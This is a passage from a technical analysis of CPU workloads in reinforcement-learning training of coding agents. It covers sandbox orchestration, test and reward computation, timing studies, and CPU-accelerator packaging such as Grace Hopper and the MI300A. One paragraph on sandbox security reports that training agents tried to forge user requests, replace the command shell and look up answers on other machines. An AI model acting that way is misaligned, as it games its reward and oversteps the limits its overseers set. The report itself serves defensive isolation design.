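Luo and colleagues measured the effect by training a coding agent on three Nvidia H200 GPUs. They raised the number of workers in the second stage from 24 to 120, while keeping 24 workers in the first stage and a limit of 120 live environments. Output rose from 147 to 410 tokens per second. The hardware stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from scheduling. But 24 simultaneous episodes gave the GPUs little to do, and a system that already kept its GPUs busier would gain less.

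Crashes are routine when thousands of sandboxes run at once. If an Orchard sandbox runs out of resources and crashes, Orchard retries it with more CPU and memory. Without the retry, the trainer would lose the rollout or might score a crash caused by a memory shortage as a bad fix. Orchard also waits a short, random time before creating each sandbox so that hundreds don't start at the same instant.

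Amazon's software retries the creation of a sandbox up to 30 times if the cluster is too busy, but it sends each command only once, because a command that seems to have failed may already have changed some files, and running it again could change them again. In one stress test, creation requests that the training software had given up on still produced sandboxes. At the peak, Amazon had at least 4,181 more live sandboxes than agents that could use them. The service now tracks each request until it has used or deleted the sandbox.

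The last task of orchestration is to distribute new weights. MCP-Universe RL can either have the same GPUs alternate between generating rollouts and updating the model, or have separate GPUs do the two jobs at the same time. In the second arrangement, called asynchronous RL, some rollouts come from an older version of the model, here at most one update behind. This cut the average training step from 1,164 to 572 seconds, even though the weights had to travel between the GPUs over an ordinary network.

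CPUs signal when the inference servers should load the new weights, but the weights themselves can bypass the CPUs, as they can on Google's TPU 8t.

### Tests, compilers, proof checkers and reward models

Running tests is the most CPU-intensive way to compute a reward. Unlike most commands in a rollout, a large test suite can keep many cores busy. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the test commands in their coding tasks so that the tests run in parallel. Their scheduling system, *ARL-Tangram*, from Xiaomi and Peking University, gives a suite more cores when they are free, choosing cores close to one another on the same server. It takes the cores back as soon as the tests finish, while the sandbox keeps its memory.

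Tests also have to run under the right conditions. Amazon checked 500 patches known to be correct and found that whether 15 of them passed depended on how it ran the tests. For 11 of these, blocking internet access was enough to change the result. Before training, Amazon therefore also uses CPU time to check that each task's correct patch passes and that an empty patch fails.

Compilers also run on CPUs. Whether code compiles can serve as a simple reward, but more often the compiler prepares a program for testing. If the task is to write fast code for an accelerator, computing the reward also requires an accelerator. DeepSeek compiles such code on CPUs, then measures its speed on a GPU. This leaves the GPU free for other measurements during compilation.

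A proof checker such as Lean compares every step of a formal mathematical proof with fixed logical rules. This branching work also belongs on a CPU. The checker can need several gigabytes of memory for a library of known theorems, but it doesn't need a repository or a web browser. Checking a business task can be simpler still. Luo and colleagues trained agents to place orders and move money in simulated applications, where a short program or database query checks for the right entry.

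For other tasks, no program can judge the answer, so a reward model, which is itself a neural network, scores the result. MCP-Universe RL uses a language model to compare a research agent's answer with the correct one. Orchard can supplement its test results by having a language model score the whole rollout on seven qualities, such as whether the agent wrote a test that reproduces the bug. Six of the seven concern how well the agent checked its own work, and they make up 85% of the combined score.

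Reward models do the same matrix arithmetic as the model in training, so they run on accelerators. Xiao and colleagues tested their system with 15 CPU servers of 256 cores each to run code and tests, and 40 separate GPUs for reward models and similar services. More CPU cores would make little difference to those GPUs, because a CPU only sends them the text and collects the score.

### Which CPUs have to be near the accelerator?

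Only the accelerator's host CPU has to be close to it. The other CPUs can be anywhere on a reasonably fast network:

| Step | Main processor | Where the CPU can be |
|---|---|---|
| Create the sandbox | CPU | Anywhere on the network |
| Load the repository | CPU and disk | With the sandbox |
| Generate an action | Accelerator, directed by its host CPU | Near the accelerator |
| Execute the action | CPU | With the sandbox |
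| Return the output | CPU | Anywhere on the network |
| Run the tests | CPU | Anywhere on the network |
| Compute the reward | CPU, or an accelerator for a reward model | Anywhere on the network |
| Send the rollout to the trainer | CPU | Anywhere on the network |
| Update the weights | Accelerator, directed by its host CPU | Near the accelerator |

The accelerator needs a nearby CPU to generate an action because a language model usually produces one token at a time for each conversation. Between tokens, software on the host CPU typically decides which conversations to process next and starts the next round of computation. A 200-token reply takes roughly 200 rounds but leads to only one command in the sandbox, so the accelerator communicates with its host far more often than with the sandbox, and a small delay in each exchange would add up. Separate host CPUs already do this work over PCIe.

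The delay in running a command in a sandbox can depend much more on software than on distance. Yan and colleagues compared three sandbox services on the same servers, using a command that does nothing. The median delay was 2 milliseconds with Amazon's service, 14 with one open-source alternative and 204 with another. Amazon had tuned its own service more carefully, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the others, but it shows that a round trip over a cluster's network can take as little as 2 milliseconds. Most of Orchard's 0.28 seconds is therefore probably due to software or to the commands themselves.

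The agent loop doesn't have to run near the accelerator. DeepSeek used to run it on the GPU servers, where other jobs often interrupt training. Each interruption stopped the agent loop even though the sandbox survived, and the software had to reconstruct the rollout from a log of earlier commands. Since its V4.1 model, DeepSeek has run the agent loop on the same CPU platform as the sandboxes. When training resumes, the GPU job reconnects and the rollout continues.

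DeepSeek also has a security reason to keep sandboxes away from its GPUs. The sandboxes run whatever code a model writes, so DeepSeek's GPU servers can reach them only through a gateway. Huang and colleagues describe agents that tried to forge user requests, replace the command shell and find answers on other machines. One agent accidentally crashed an operating-system kernel with an ordinary text search. If sandboxes ran on CPU cores in a TPU's package, Google would have to make sure such a crash couldn't also stop the TPU.

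Google already sells separate CPU machines for this work. In *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) recommend virtual machines with Google's Axion processors for running agents, and others with Intel and AMD processors for calculating RL rewards and orchestrating agents. This shows that Google considers CPUs outside the TPU server suitable for at least some of its customers' RL work, although the source is advertising and doesn't reveal how Google trains Gemini.

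## How much time do accelerators lose waiting for CPU work?

CPUs can do most of their RL work anywhere on a fast network, but accelerators may still have to wait for the results. Researchers at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology timed this in detail. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ROLLART*, trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs. The model learned to fix bugs from the SWE-bench collection, in batches of 128 rollouts. Five training steps without environment failures took 366 seconds on average:

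| Part of the step | Share | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 54% | 197 s |
| Updating the model | 23% | 84 s |
| Preparing environments | 15% | 55 s |
| Everything else | 8% | 29 s |

GPUs do the first two jobs, which together take 77% of the step. Preparing an environment (env.reset in the code) means downloading its image and starting a container. If this took no time, the step would still last 311 seconds, so faster preparation could make the step at most about 1.18 times as fast. Executing the model's commands presumably falls under "everything else".

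Five other steps, in which some environments timed out, averaged 513 seconds. In these steps, env.reset took 78% of rollout time, which excludes updating the model. In Alibaba's production data, such failures occur in about one step in ten. At that rate, they would lengthen this job's average step by about 4%, since each affected step takes 147 seconds longer.

Gao and colleagues blame the longest delays on two kinds of congestion. When many servers download images at once, they fill the network, and when many containers start on one server, they compete for its CPU and disks. The timings don't show how much each contributes.

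### What ROLLART changed

ROLLART, the training system that Gao and colleagues built, mainly changes which steps have to wait for others. A simple RL system handles environments in batches. The model writes one command for each rollout, and all the environments have to respond before it writes the next ones, so a single slow test run delays every other rollout in that turn. This waiting made rollouts take up to 21.3% longer than they would under ideal execution.

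In ROLLART, each rollout continues as soon as its own environment responds. Gao and colleagues tested this by adding artificial delays that averaged 10 seconds per turn. When the delays had a standard deviation of 1 second, the average step was 1.23 times as fast as with batches. With the same average delay but a standard deviation of 10 seconds, it was 2.27 times as fast. A system can therefore lose a lot of time to uneven delays even if the average delay is acceptable.

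ROLLART can also start more rollouts than it needs and abandon the slowest, which made rollouts up to 1.62 times as fast on a mathematics task. Alibaba added an image cache between the servers and the registry to speed up downloads. After that, more than 99.99% of environment preparations finished within a minute.

Gao and colleagues compared the full ROLLART system with simpler ones on 128 GPUs. Running environments and reward calculations independently, with the latter on servers that start on demand, raised throughput by 1.40 to 2.40 times over a plain synchronous system. The rest of ROLLART cut the average step time for a 32-billion-weight model by a further factor of 2.05. That second gain came mostly from asynchronous RL and from matching tasks to suitable GPU types, so it is weak evidence about environment delay. The environments ran on separate CPU servers throughout.

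### How one slow rollout idles a whole batch

Rollout times vary greatly even when no environment fails. In *HEDDLE*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) timed Qwen3 coding agents on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median.

In synchronous RL, the model update can't start until the last rollout has finished. Suppose a batch has eight rollouts, each on its own accelerator. Seven take 100 seconds and the eighth takes 400. The batch occupies eight accelerators for 400 seconds, or 3,200 accelerator-seconds, but the rollouts use only 7 × 100 + 400 = 1,100 of them. The accelerators are idle for the other 2,100, which is 66% of the time. (A real accelerator handles many rollouts at once, so it would be underused for most of this time rather than completely idle.)

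If the slow rollout spends 60 of its 400 seconds running commands, CPUs that are twice as fast would save 30 seconds and shorten the batch by 7.5%. Speeding up the commands in the other seven rollouts wouldn't shorten the batch. If the slow rollout takes longer because the model writes four times as much text, faster CPUs can do little to shorten it.

Zhang and colleagues express the time for a batch as a formula:

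batch time = the largest value, over all rollouts, of (queueing time + tokens × time per token × interference + tool time)

Interference is the factor by which other rollouts on the same GPU slow this one down. Only the last term, tool time, is time spent running commands. Token counts and tool time both varied widely between rollouts, with a few very high values.

HEDDLE, the system Zhang and colleagues built, runs tool calls on cloud services that add capacity on demand, and focuses on using the GPUs better. It predicts which rollouts will be long, moves them to the front of the queue, runs them alongside fewer other rollouts and gives them more GPUs. This raised rollout throughput by up to 2.5 times over existing systems. Much of the slow-rollout problem can therefore be solved without changing the CPUs, though the experiment doesn't show how much throughput faster CPUs would have added.

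### When accelerators wait for other accelerators

Even in asynchronous RL, the GPUs that update the model can run out of data. When Gao and colleagues trained a much larger model, with hundreds of billions of weights, on more than 3,000 GPUs, the updating GPUs spent up to 62% of an iteration idle, waiting for enough finished rollouts.

This figure covers only the updating GPUs. There were five generating GPUs for every updating GPU, so if the generating GPUs stayed busy, the idle time was only about 10% of total GPU time. Gao and colleagues estimate that removing the wait entirely would have cut training time by 22%. Some of that wait may not have been for CPU work, because a rollout can be late either because of its environment or because the model is still generating text.

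Amazon's measurements separate waiting for CPU work from waiting for token generation, and they are the clearest case in which token generation dominates. Yan and colleagues studied 122 training runs of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on coding tasks. Most runs used 16 Nvidia B200 GPUs, eight to generate text and eight to update the model. In three of the four groups of runs, the updating GPUs spent 65% to 78% of each step waiting for data. But in a sample of rollouts, the sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model's next command, so the updating GPUs were mostly waiting for the generating GPUs.

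Yan and colleagues then traced 3,734 steps from production and controlled experiments. For each wait, they identified the rollout that ended it and checked what that rollout had been doing in the meantime. These are the CPU-related parts:

| What the last rollout was doing | Share of step time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for its first sandbox | At most 0.9% |
| Waiting for a fresh sandbox for the tests | 4.5–6.8% |
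| Running one test suite | 8–11% |
| Running two test suites | 38% |

Running the tests took more time than creating the sandboxes. These shares also don't translate directly into savings, because when one rollout gets faster, training may still have to wait for another. Amazon prepared test sandboxes in advance, which cut the typical wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds. In three pairs of runs, steps after the first were 8.7 seconds shorter on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from 38 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer, so the experiment doesn't show that training got faster.

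Preparing environments took 15% of the step at Alibaba, but waiting for the first sandbox took less than 1% at Amazon. One likely reason is that Amazon trained asynchronously, so other rollouts continued while a sandbox started. Each Amazon run also used only 24 to 88 different images, which servers could keep on their disks. The results depend at least as much on how a company organizes its training as on its CPUs.

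Accelerators can also be idle for reasons unrelated to CPUs. In another Alibaba test, four GPUs dedicated to a reward model were busy only 7.4% of the time because finished rollouts arrived in bursts.

### How much time do agents spend on tools?

Several studies have measured agents outside training. These agents work much as rollouts do, so the studies help show how the way time is split between the model and its tools depends on the task and the hardware.

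Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, tested five agents on two systems. The first combined a 64-core Intel server CPU with an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The second was Nvidia's GH200, which combines a 72-core Grace CPU with a faster GPU, the H200. The share of time spent outside the model ranged from about an eighth to almost nine-tenths:

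| Agent's task | RTX Pro 6000 system | GH200 system |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a 115 GB document collection | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Calculating the shapes of large molecules | 85% | 88% |
| Writing and running code | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
| Solving maths problems with an online calculator | About 12% | About 23% |

The fifth agent searched the web, and its times depended heavily on how quickly websites responded.

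A faster GPU increases the share of time an agent spends running tools, even if the tools take as long as before. Suppose an agent spends 60 seconds generating text and 40 seconds running code. If a new GPU generates text three times as fast, the total falls to 20 + 40 = 60 seconds, and running code rises from 40% to 67% of the total. The same would happen with a faster TPU unless its CPUs also improved.

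However, the highest shares come from tasks that need an unusual amount of CPU work. The document search, for example, compared each query with the whole collection instead of using a faster approximate method. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion weights, and a larger model would usually take longer to generate each reply. Two of the five people who wrote the study work at Intel, which sells CPUs.

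The CPU can be mostly idle even when an agent spends much of its time outside the model. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 144 coding tasks on a 24-core desktop computer, using the agent Claude Code with two different models. The models accounted for 40% to 45% of the time, starting the container and the agent for 31% to 48%, and tools for 13% to 24%. Average CPU use was 13% of a single core with one model and 8% with the other.

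### Too few cores or slow cores?

Adding cores helps when many commands compete for them. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, tested this on a cloud machine with 24 vCPUs. The agents used Google's Gemini 3 Flash model over the internet. Choi and colleagues recorded the model's replies and replayed them, so that every test involved the same commands. They then raised the number of cores available to the tools from two to eight, with a new task of each type arriving every two seconds:

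| Task | Speed-up with four times the cores |
|---|---|
| Searching a local document collection | 13 times |
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench) | 1.88 times |
| Searching the web | 1.04 times |

Quadrupling the number of cores can bring a 13-fold gain because work queues up when it arrives faster than the cores can finish it, and with enough cores the queue disappears.

The gain from extra cores in bug fixing shrank from 1.88 to 1.09 times when the model took three times as long to reply. Slower replies spread the commands out, so fewer of them competed for the cores at once. The benefit of extra cores therefore depends on the accelerator's speed.

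Raj and colleagues also ran short of cores when they doubled the number of simultaneous coding tasks from 64 to 128, which exceeded the core count on both systems. The average command then took 1.53 times as long on the Intel CPU and 1.94 times as long on the Grace CPU, while the average model reply took only 18% and 6% longer, respectively.

In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) varied the settings of one desktop processor, an Intel Core i9, to separate the effect of core count from that of core speed. They replayed 39 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and subtracted the time for the model's replies. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz made the CPU-side work 1.15 times as fast for a single agent and 1.34 times as fast for eight agents on eight cores.

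These gains are small for a clock that runs 2.2 times as fast. They are consistent with only about a quarter of a single agent's time depending on clock speed, and just under half with eight agents. Giving a single agent more cores helped even less, with a speedup of at most 1.05 times, probably because most of its commands run one after another.

Doubling the data rate of the computer's memory changed the typical time by about 1%. The TPU's fast HBM would therefore probably do little to speed up command-line work like this on the rumoured chip's CPU cores.

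### Image downloads and storage

In Amazon's comparison, creating a sandbox took about 17 seconds with an image download and about 4 seconds without one. This isolates the download time better than Alibaba's timings do, but it still combines the network transfer with unpacking the files.

Storage can cause delays even without a download. Zheng and colleagues excluded downloads from their measurements, but starting the container and the agent still took 31% to 48% of the time. Most of this was spent adjusting the ownership of files in the image, which takes longer for larger images. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that copying and resetting files, including an unpacked Python installation, took nearly half the time spent preparing coding environments during RL with a 3-billion-weight model.

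Disks can also delay the commands themselves. In BigCodeBench, one of Choi and colleagues' coding tests, the agents wrote about 200 MB per second to a disk that could handle 207. When tasks arrived twelve times as often, each one took 6.4 times as long, and the cores spent more of their time waiting for the disk. Extra cores would have waited for the same disk, whether or not they were in the chip package.

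### Outside services and memory

Choi and colleagues found that their web-search agents spent 49% of their time waiting for web services and 10.5% running local tools, so quadrupling the number of CPU cores made the agents only 4% faster.

A memory shortage is harder to see in timings because it mainly limits how many sandboxes can run at once. The coding tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured each needed up to 2 to 4 GB at their peak. If they all peaked together, a computer with 128 GB could hold 32 to 64 of them, and they would use less than 36% of its CPU capacity. This estimate is based on measurements of single tasks, and it is cautious because the peaks last only a second or two.

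*VenusRL* (2026), which describes another RL system, reports the same memory limit in production. Sandboxes run more slowly if they share too few cores, but no new sandbox can start once memory runs out. Sandboxes used only about 8% of a server's memory on average, so part of the shortage comes from memory that is reserved but unused, as at Amazon. The trainer then has to wait for a free sandbox, and a faster CPU wouldn't shorten that wait.

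### Sandbox software

The software that manages sandboxes also adds delay. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compares identical commands run in plain containers, a hosted sandbox service, containers under Kubernetes and virtual machines. The time until the first command could run differed by a factor of up to 110. A rollout of 150 actions took between 23.4 and 42.5 seconds, not counting time spent on the model or the reward.

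That is 0.16 to 0.28 seconds per action, including the start, which is close to the 0.28 seconds per command measured for Orchard. Over a million rollouts, the difference between the fastest and slowest options would be about 5,300 hours of sandbox server work. Accelerators would lose that time only if they had no other work while they waited. Graviet and colleagues work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes, and the hosted service started fastest in their tests.

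### Is the link to blame?

The studies differ in which causes they can tell apart:

| Study | Can tell apart | Cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text generation, environment preparation, data transfer | Downloads, busy CPUs and busy disks during preparation |
| Yan and colleagues | Text generation, sandbox creation with and without a download, tests | Too few cores and slow cores during tests |
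| Zhang and colleagues | Queueing, text generation, tools | Causes of slow tools |
| Raj and colleagues | Model, tools, too many tasks for the cores | Effects of the CPU, the GPU and the link between them |
| Choi and colleagues | Too few cores, slow disks, outside services | Slow cores and other limits on a single command |
| Adiletta and colleagues | Number of cores, clock speed, memory speed | Storage and other waits that don't depend on the clock |
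| Zheng and colleagues | Model, startup, tools | CPU and disk time during startup |
| Graviet and colleagues | Startup, commands, management software | Cores, disks and network |

None of these studies changes only the link between the CPU and the accelerator. Raj and colleagues come closest, because the GH200 connects its CPU and GPU much faster than PCIe does, but its CPU and GPU also differ from those in the other system. Tools still took up to 89% of the time on the GH200, so a fast link doesn't speed up slow tools.

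Gao and colleagues measured how long it took to move data between the environments and the GPUs, which were in separate clusters. Each exchange took 0.02 seconds on average and 1.4 seconds at most. A SWE-bench rollout has 30 to 50 turns, so at the average rate its transfers take about one second in total. Placing the sandbox beside the accelerator could save roughly that second, while the team measured 55 seconds for preparing environments.

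The host CPU also does work between the model's tokens and at the start of each reply, which sandbox measurements don't capture. Adiletta and colleagues cite a test of Qwen3-32B in which converting text into tokens took up to 49% of the wait for the first new token when the GPU already had the earlier text in its KV cache. The accelerator does wait for the CPU in that case, but a faster link wouldn't shorten the delay because it comes from the CPU's computation.

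## What changes physically when CPU cores move into the accelerator's package?

Putting CPU cores in an accelerator's package shortens the wires between the two from centimetres to millimetres. It can also let both use the same memory, but designers can make that choice separately. Nvidia's Grace CPU and the GPU beside it can read each other's memory although they are in different packages, and CPU cores inside a TPU's package could still have their own memory.

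Vellaisamy, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures*, distinguish three arrangements:

- Loosely coupled: a separate CPU connects to the accelerator over PCIe, as in Google's TPU servers.
- Closely coupled: the CPU and the accelerator have separate packages and separate memories, but a faster link lets each use the other's memory. Nvidia's Grace Hopper, a Grace CPU and a Hopper GPU on one board, is an example.
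- Tightly coupled: CPU and accelerator chiplets are in one package and share one physical memory. AMD's MI300A works this way.

Figures for peak speeds and energy use come mainly from the manufacturers. *NVIDIA Grace*, a Hot Chips conference talk by Nvidia engineer Evans, gives the figures for Nvidia's link. *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues, 2024), a paper by AMD engineers, describes the MI300A. *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs* (Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed independent tests of the MI300A's memory by researchers at Sweden's KTH and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

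| | Separate CPU, PCIe Gen5 | Separate CPU, coherent link (Grace Hopper) | CPU chiplets in the package (MI300A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak bandwidth | 128 GB/s, both directions together (Evans) | 900 GB/s, both directions together (Evans) | 5,300 GB/s to the shared memory (Smith and colleagues) |
| Latency | 2.3–2.4 microseconds to start an empty GPU task (Vellaisamy and colleagues) | 2.8 microseconds to start an empty GPU task (Vellaisamy and colleagues) | About 0.24 microseconds for the CPU to read shared memory, 0.33–0.35 for the GPU (Wahlgren and colleagues) |
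| Energy per bit | More than 6.5 picojoules (calculated from Evans) | 1.3 picojoules (Evans) | 0.4 picojoules between the base chiplets (Smith and colleagues) |
| Memory | Separate | Two memories, each open to both processors | One memory for both |

The bandwidth figures for PCIe and Grace Hopper describe traffic between a CPU and a GPU, while the MI300A figure describes the speed of the memory that its CPU and GPU share. The latency figures aren't directly comparable either, because starting a GPU task involves software on the CPU and reading memory doesn't. They aren't evidence that the MI300A starts tasks faster than the other two.

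A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. The PCIe figure follows from Evans's statement that Nvidia's link is more than five times as efficient as PCIe. Newer versions of PCIe haven't obviously closed the gap, since Nvidia's *NVLink-C2C* page claims an advantage of up to six times over PCIe Gen 6.

tbreak expects CPU cores in the package to improve the TPU's power efficiency. The saving per bit could be large, but the total would be small. A PCIe Gen5 link running at full speed in both directions carries 1,024 gigabits per second. At 6.5 picojoules per bit, that takes about 6.7 watts. The same traffic would take 0.4 watts at the MI300A's rate, a saving of about 6 watts. For comparison, Vellaisamy and colleagues list their Grace Hopper system at 900 watts. The text that passes between a model and its sandboxes would use only a tiny part of the link's capacity, so the saving on that traffic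 would be far below 6 watts.

### Why short, dense wires need less energy

To send a bit, a chip changes the voltage on a wire by moving electric charge onto or off it. For a short wire, each change uses roughly this much energy:

energy = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire stores per volt, and it grows with the wire's length. A wire one-tenth as long that operates at half the voltage therefore needs one-fortieth of the energy.

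Long, fast connections also take extra energy because their signals degrade along the way. At PCIe Gen5's 32 gigabits per second, each bit lasts about 31 trillionths of a second, and the signal travels about 5 millimetres along a circuit board in that time. A 20-centimetre wire therefore carries about 40 bits at once. The bits weaken, reflect off connectors and blur into one another, so the transmitter has to send a stronger signal and the receiver needs extra circuits to recover them.

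Designers run these wires so fast because few of them fit. Every signal that leaves a package needs its own solder ball or pin, which is large compared with the wiring on a chip. A circuit called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) merges many slow signals into a few fast ones, and a second SerDes separates them at the other end.

Chips in the same package can have many more connections between them than chips in separate packages. The MI300A has solder bumps as little as 35 micrometres apart under its base chiplets, or about 800 per square millimetre on a square grid. The copper connections between those chiplets and the ones on top are 9 micrometres apart, or about 12,000 per square millimetre on a square grid. With so many wires, each one can be slower and simpler. According to Smith and colleagues, the links between the base chiplets carry more than ten times as much data per square millimetre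 as a conventional SerDes.

The shorter distance itself saves very little time. A signal crosses 30 centimetres of circuit board in about 2 nanoseconds, while starting an empty GPU task over PCIe took more than 2,000 nanoseconds. Nearly all of that delay comes from the circuits and software at either end. A link inside the package can omit some of these circuits, but much of the software stays unless someone rewrites it.

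### Grace and Vera: a faster link between separate packages

Nvidia's link, NVLink-C2C, carries up to 450 GB/s in each direction on Grace Hopper, seven times as much as sixteen lanes of PCIe Gen5. It is also coherent, which means the hardware tracks the copies of recently used data that processors keep in their caches, and updates or discards a copy when the data changes. Otherwise, programs would have to do this themselves to stop the GPU from calculating with an old value after the CPU had changed it.

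Nvidia built this link mainly to give the GPU more memory. HBM is fast but expensive. Evans estimated that it costs more than three times as much per gigabyte as the LPDDR5X memory attached to Grace, a type also used in phones. Grace can have up to 512 GB of LPDDR5X. Before the chip went into production, Evans estimated that the GPU would read this memory at 429 GB/s, close to the link's limit. He calculated that the extra memory would cut the number of GPUs needed to hold a training job for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to a quarter. Wong and Patel say it can also store a language model's KV cache when the cache outgrows the HBM.

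Nvidia doubled the link to 1.8 TB/s for Grace's successor, Vera. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts that at seven times the speed of PCIe Gen 6. But Nvidia lists this figure for one Vera CPU with two Rubin GPUs. If the GPUs share the link equally, each gets 900 GB/s, counting both directions, which is the same as the single GPU in Grace Hopper.

GPU memory has meanwhile become much faster. According to Nvidia's description of Grace Hopper, Hopper's HBM reaches up to 3 TB/s, about 7 times the speed of the CPU link in one direction. Rubin's HBM reaches 19.2 TB/s, about 43 times the link's one-way speed. Nvidia evidently saw less need to speed up each GPU's link to the CPU than to speed up its memory.

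Google could get coherent memory with a separate host CPU if both the TPU and the CPU supported a suitable link. The link wouldn't have to be especially fast. AMD says the MI455X, its AI accelerator for 2026, has a coherent link to a separate EPYC processor with a peak of 256 GB/s, counting both directions. Sixteen lanes of PCIe Gen 6 have the same raw speed.

### How AMD built the MI300A

AMD calls the MI300A an accelerated processing unit (APU), its term for a combined CPU and GPU. The package contains 13 chiplets. Four form the base, which holds a shared cache, connections to the outside and the wiring that carries data around the package. Three CPU chiplets sit on top of one base chiplet, and six GPU chiplets sit in pairs on the other three. Each CPU chiplet has eight Zen 4 cores, for a total of 24.

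HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI300 Series Architecture Deep Dive Reveal* identifies the stacking method as SoIC, the TSMC process that SemiAnalysis mentioned as one of AMD's strengths. SoIC's direct copper bonds allow the 9-micrometre spacing. The base chiplets sit on a silicon interposer, a thin piece of silicon whose fine wiring connects them to one another and to eight stacks of HBM totalling 128 GB.

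For this package, Smith and colleagues adapted the CPU chiplet from AMD's EPYC server processors by fitting the extra connections into unused space. The chiplet can use either its ordinary interface or the stacked one, depending on the product. AMD could perhaps reuse such a chiplet in a TPU package, but the base under it would have to suit Google's chiplets too.

The CPU cores take space that could have gone to the accelerator. The MI300X, a version without CPU cores, has eight GPU chiplets on the same kind of base. According to AMD training slides published by DiRAC, it has 304 compute units, the GPU's basic processing blocks, while the MI300A has 228. AMD gave up a quarter of the compute units to fit 24 CPU cores. The MI300X also has more memory, 192 GB, but that is because its HBM stacks have more layers.

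The best-known machine built with the MI300A is El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore that has 44,544 of them. It ranked first on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in November 2025, according to *SOLANET* (2026), a paper on software for comparing items in very large data sets. Many scientific programs alternate between CPU and GPU work on the same large arrays, so they have more to gain from shared memory than a coding agent that exchanges short pieces of text with its sandbox.

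### Why AMD abandoned earlier designs

AMD considered a combined package for Frontier, an earlier supercomputer, but used separate CPUs and GPUs joined by a coherent link. Smith and colleagues describe two rejected designs.

One design stacked HBM on top of GPU chiplets, which sat on another layer of active silicon. AMD could not have developed the assembly process in time, and the stack would have produced more heat than cooling systems at the time could remove.

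The other design was less ambitious and reused the central input/output chiplet from AMD's server processors. AMD had built that chiplet for ordinary server memory, so its links were too slow for HBM. Data going from HBM to the CPU had to cross two links between chiplets. The layout also left the two GPU sections far apart and blocked some external connections.

These problems show that the layout inside the package matters as much as having everything in one package. If Google placed an existing CPU beside an existing TPU, the CPU could still have a slow, indirect route to the TPU's memory. AMD solved this for the MI300A by designing a new base chiplet, and Google might have to do something similar.

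The MI300A's very fast connections also end at the edge of the package. El Capitan groups four MI300As on a board. *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (Schieffer, Wahlgren and colleagues, 2025) reports that the links between any two of them carry at most 128 GB/s in each direction. That is twice the bandwidth of a PCIe Gen5 link but about 1/41 the bandwidth of an MI300A's own HBM. CPU cores in a TPU's package would likewise be closest to that one TPU, while Google links thousands of TPUs to train a model.

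### What shared memory removes

With separate memories, a program typically has to:

1. reserve space in the CPU's memory and again in the GPU's memory;
2. have the CPU write the input into its own memory;
3. copy the input to the GPU;
4. run the calculation on the GPU;
5. copy the result back.

When the CPU and GPU share one memory, the program reserves space once. The CPU writes the input there, the GPU works on it, and the CPU reads the result after the GPU finishes. The program no longer has to copy the data or keep duplicate buffers.

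Software can imitate shared memory on PCIe systems by moving data automatically whenever a processor needs it, a step the MI300A doesn't need. But Wahlgren and colleagues cite a study in which programs that relied on this automatic movement often took two to three times as long as those with explicit copies, and sometimes 14 times as long.

To measure the benefit, Wahlgren and colleagues ran six scientific programs on the MI300A. They compared versions that still made copies with versions rewritten for shared memory:

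| Program | Effect of switching to shared memory |
|---|---|
| backprop | Total time fell by 19%, memory use also fell |
| dwt2d | Main calculation took 86% less time, total time hardly changed |
| srad_v1 | Little effect on calculation time, less memory used |
| hotspot | Competitive speed, less memory used |
| heartwall | 18% slower at first, equally fast after further rewriting |
| nn | Much slower calculation, less memory used |

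Memory use fell by 10% to 44% in four of the programs and stayed the same in dwt2d and heartwall. The speed results were less consistent. In dwt2d, copying had taken up most of the calculation phase, but reading and writing files took up most of the total time, so removing the copies barely helped. It would probably also barely help a coding rollout that spends most of its time generating text, starting containers and running tests.

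Both versions ran on the MI300A, so these results measure the gain from using its shared memory, not how the chip compares with a separate CPU and GPU.

### What shared memory leaves

Old software may keep copying data even when the copies serve no purpose. On the MI300A, the standard copy command moved data between "CPU memory" and "GPU memory" at only 58 GB/s, slightly slower than a PCIe Gen5 link, although both are parts of the same HBM. A different setting raised the speed to 850 GB/s, but a program that makes no copy avoids the delay entirely.

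The GPU's memory bandwidth also depends heavily on how a program reserves memory. The GPU reached 3.5 to 3.6 TB/s with AMD's own allocation function but only 1.8 to 1.9 TB/s with the standard one that CPU programs use. AMD's function reserves larger continuous blocks, which the GPU can look up more efficiently. *SOLANET* therefore uses AMD's function for its main data.

Another delay arises because the CPU and the GPU have separate page tables, the lists a processor uses to find each block of a program's data in physical memory. If the GPU needs a block that isn't in its own table, it has to wait for software to add the entry. Wahlgren and colleagues measured this wait at 16 to 18 microseconds, about 50 times as long as an ordinary read from HBM. Such delays caused the slowdown in nn. Programmers who know about the problem can avoid it by reserving memory in advance.

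CPU cores also can't use most of HBM's speed. All 24 cores together reached 208 GB/s, about 4% of the theoretical peak. *Comparing CPU and GPU compute of PERMANOVA on MI300A* (2025) reports nearly the same result, with about 0.2 TB/s for the CPU cores and 3.0 TB/s for the GPU. A simple relation helps to explain the difference:

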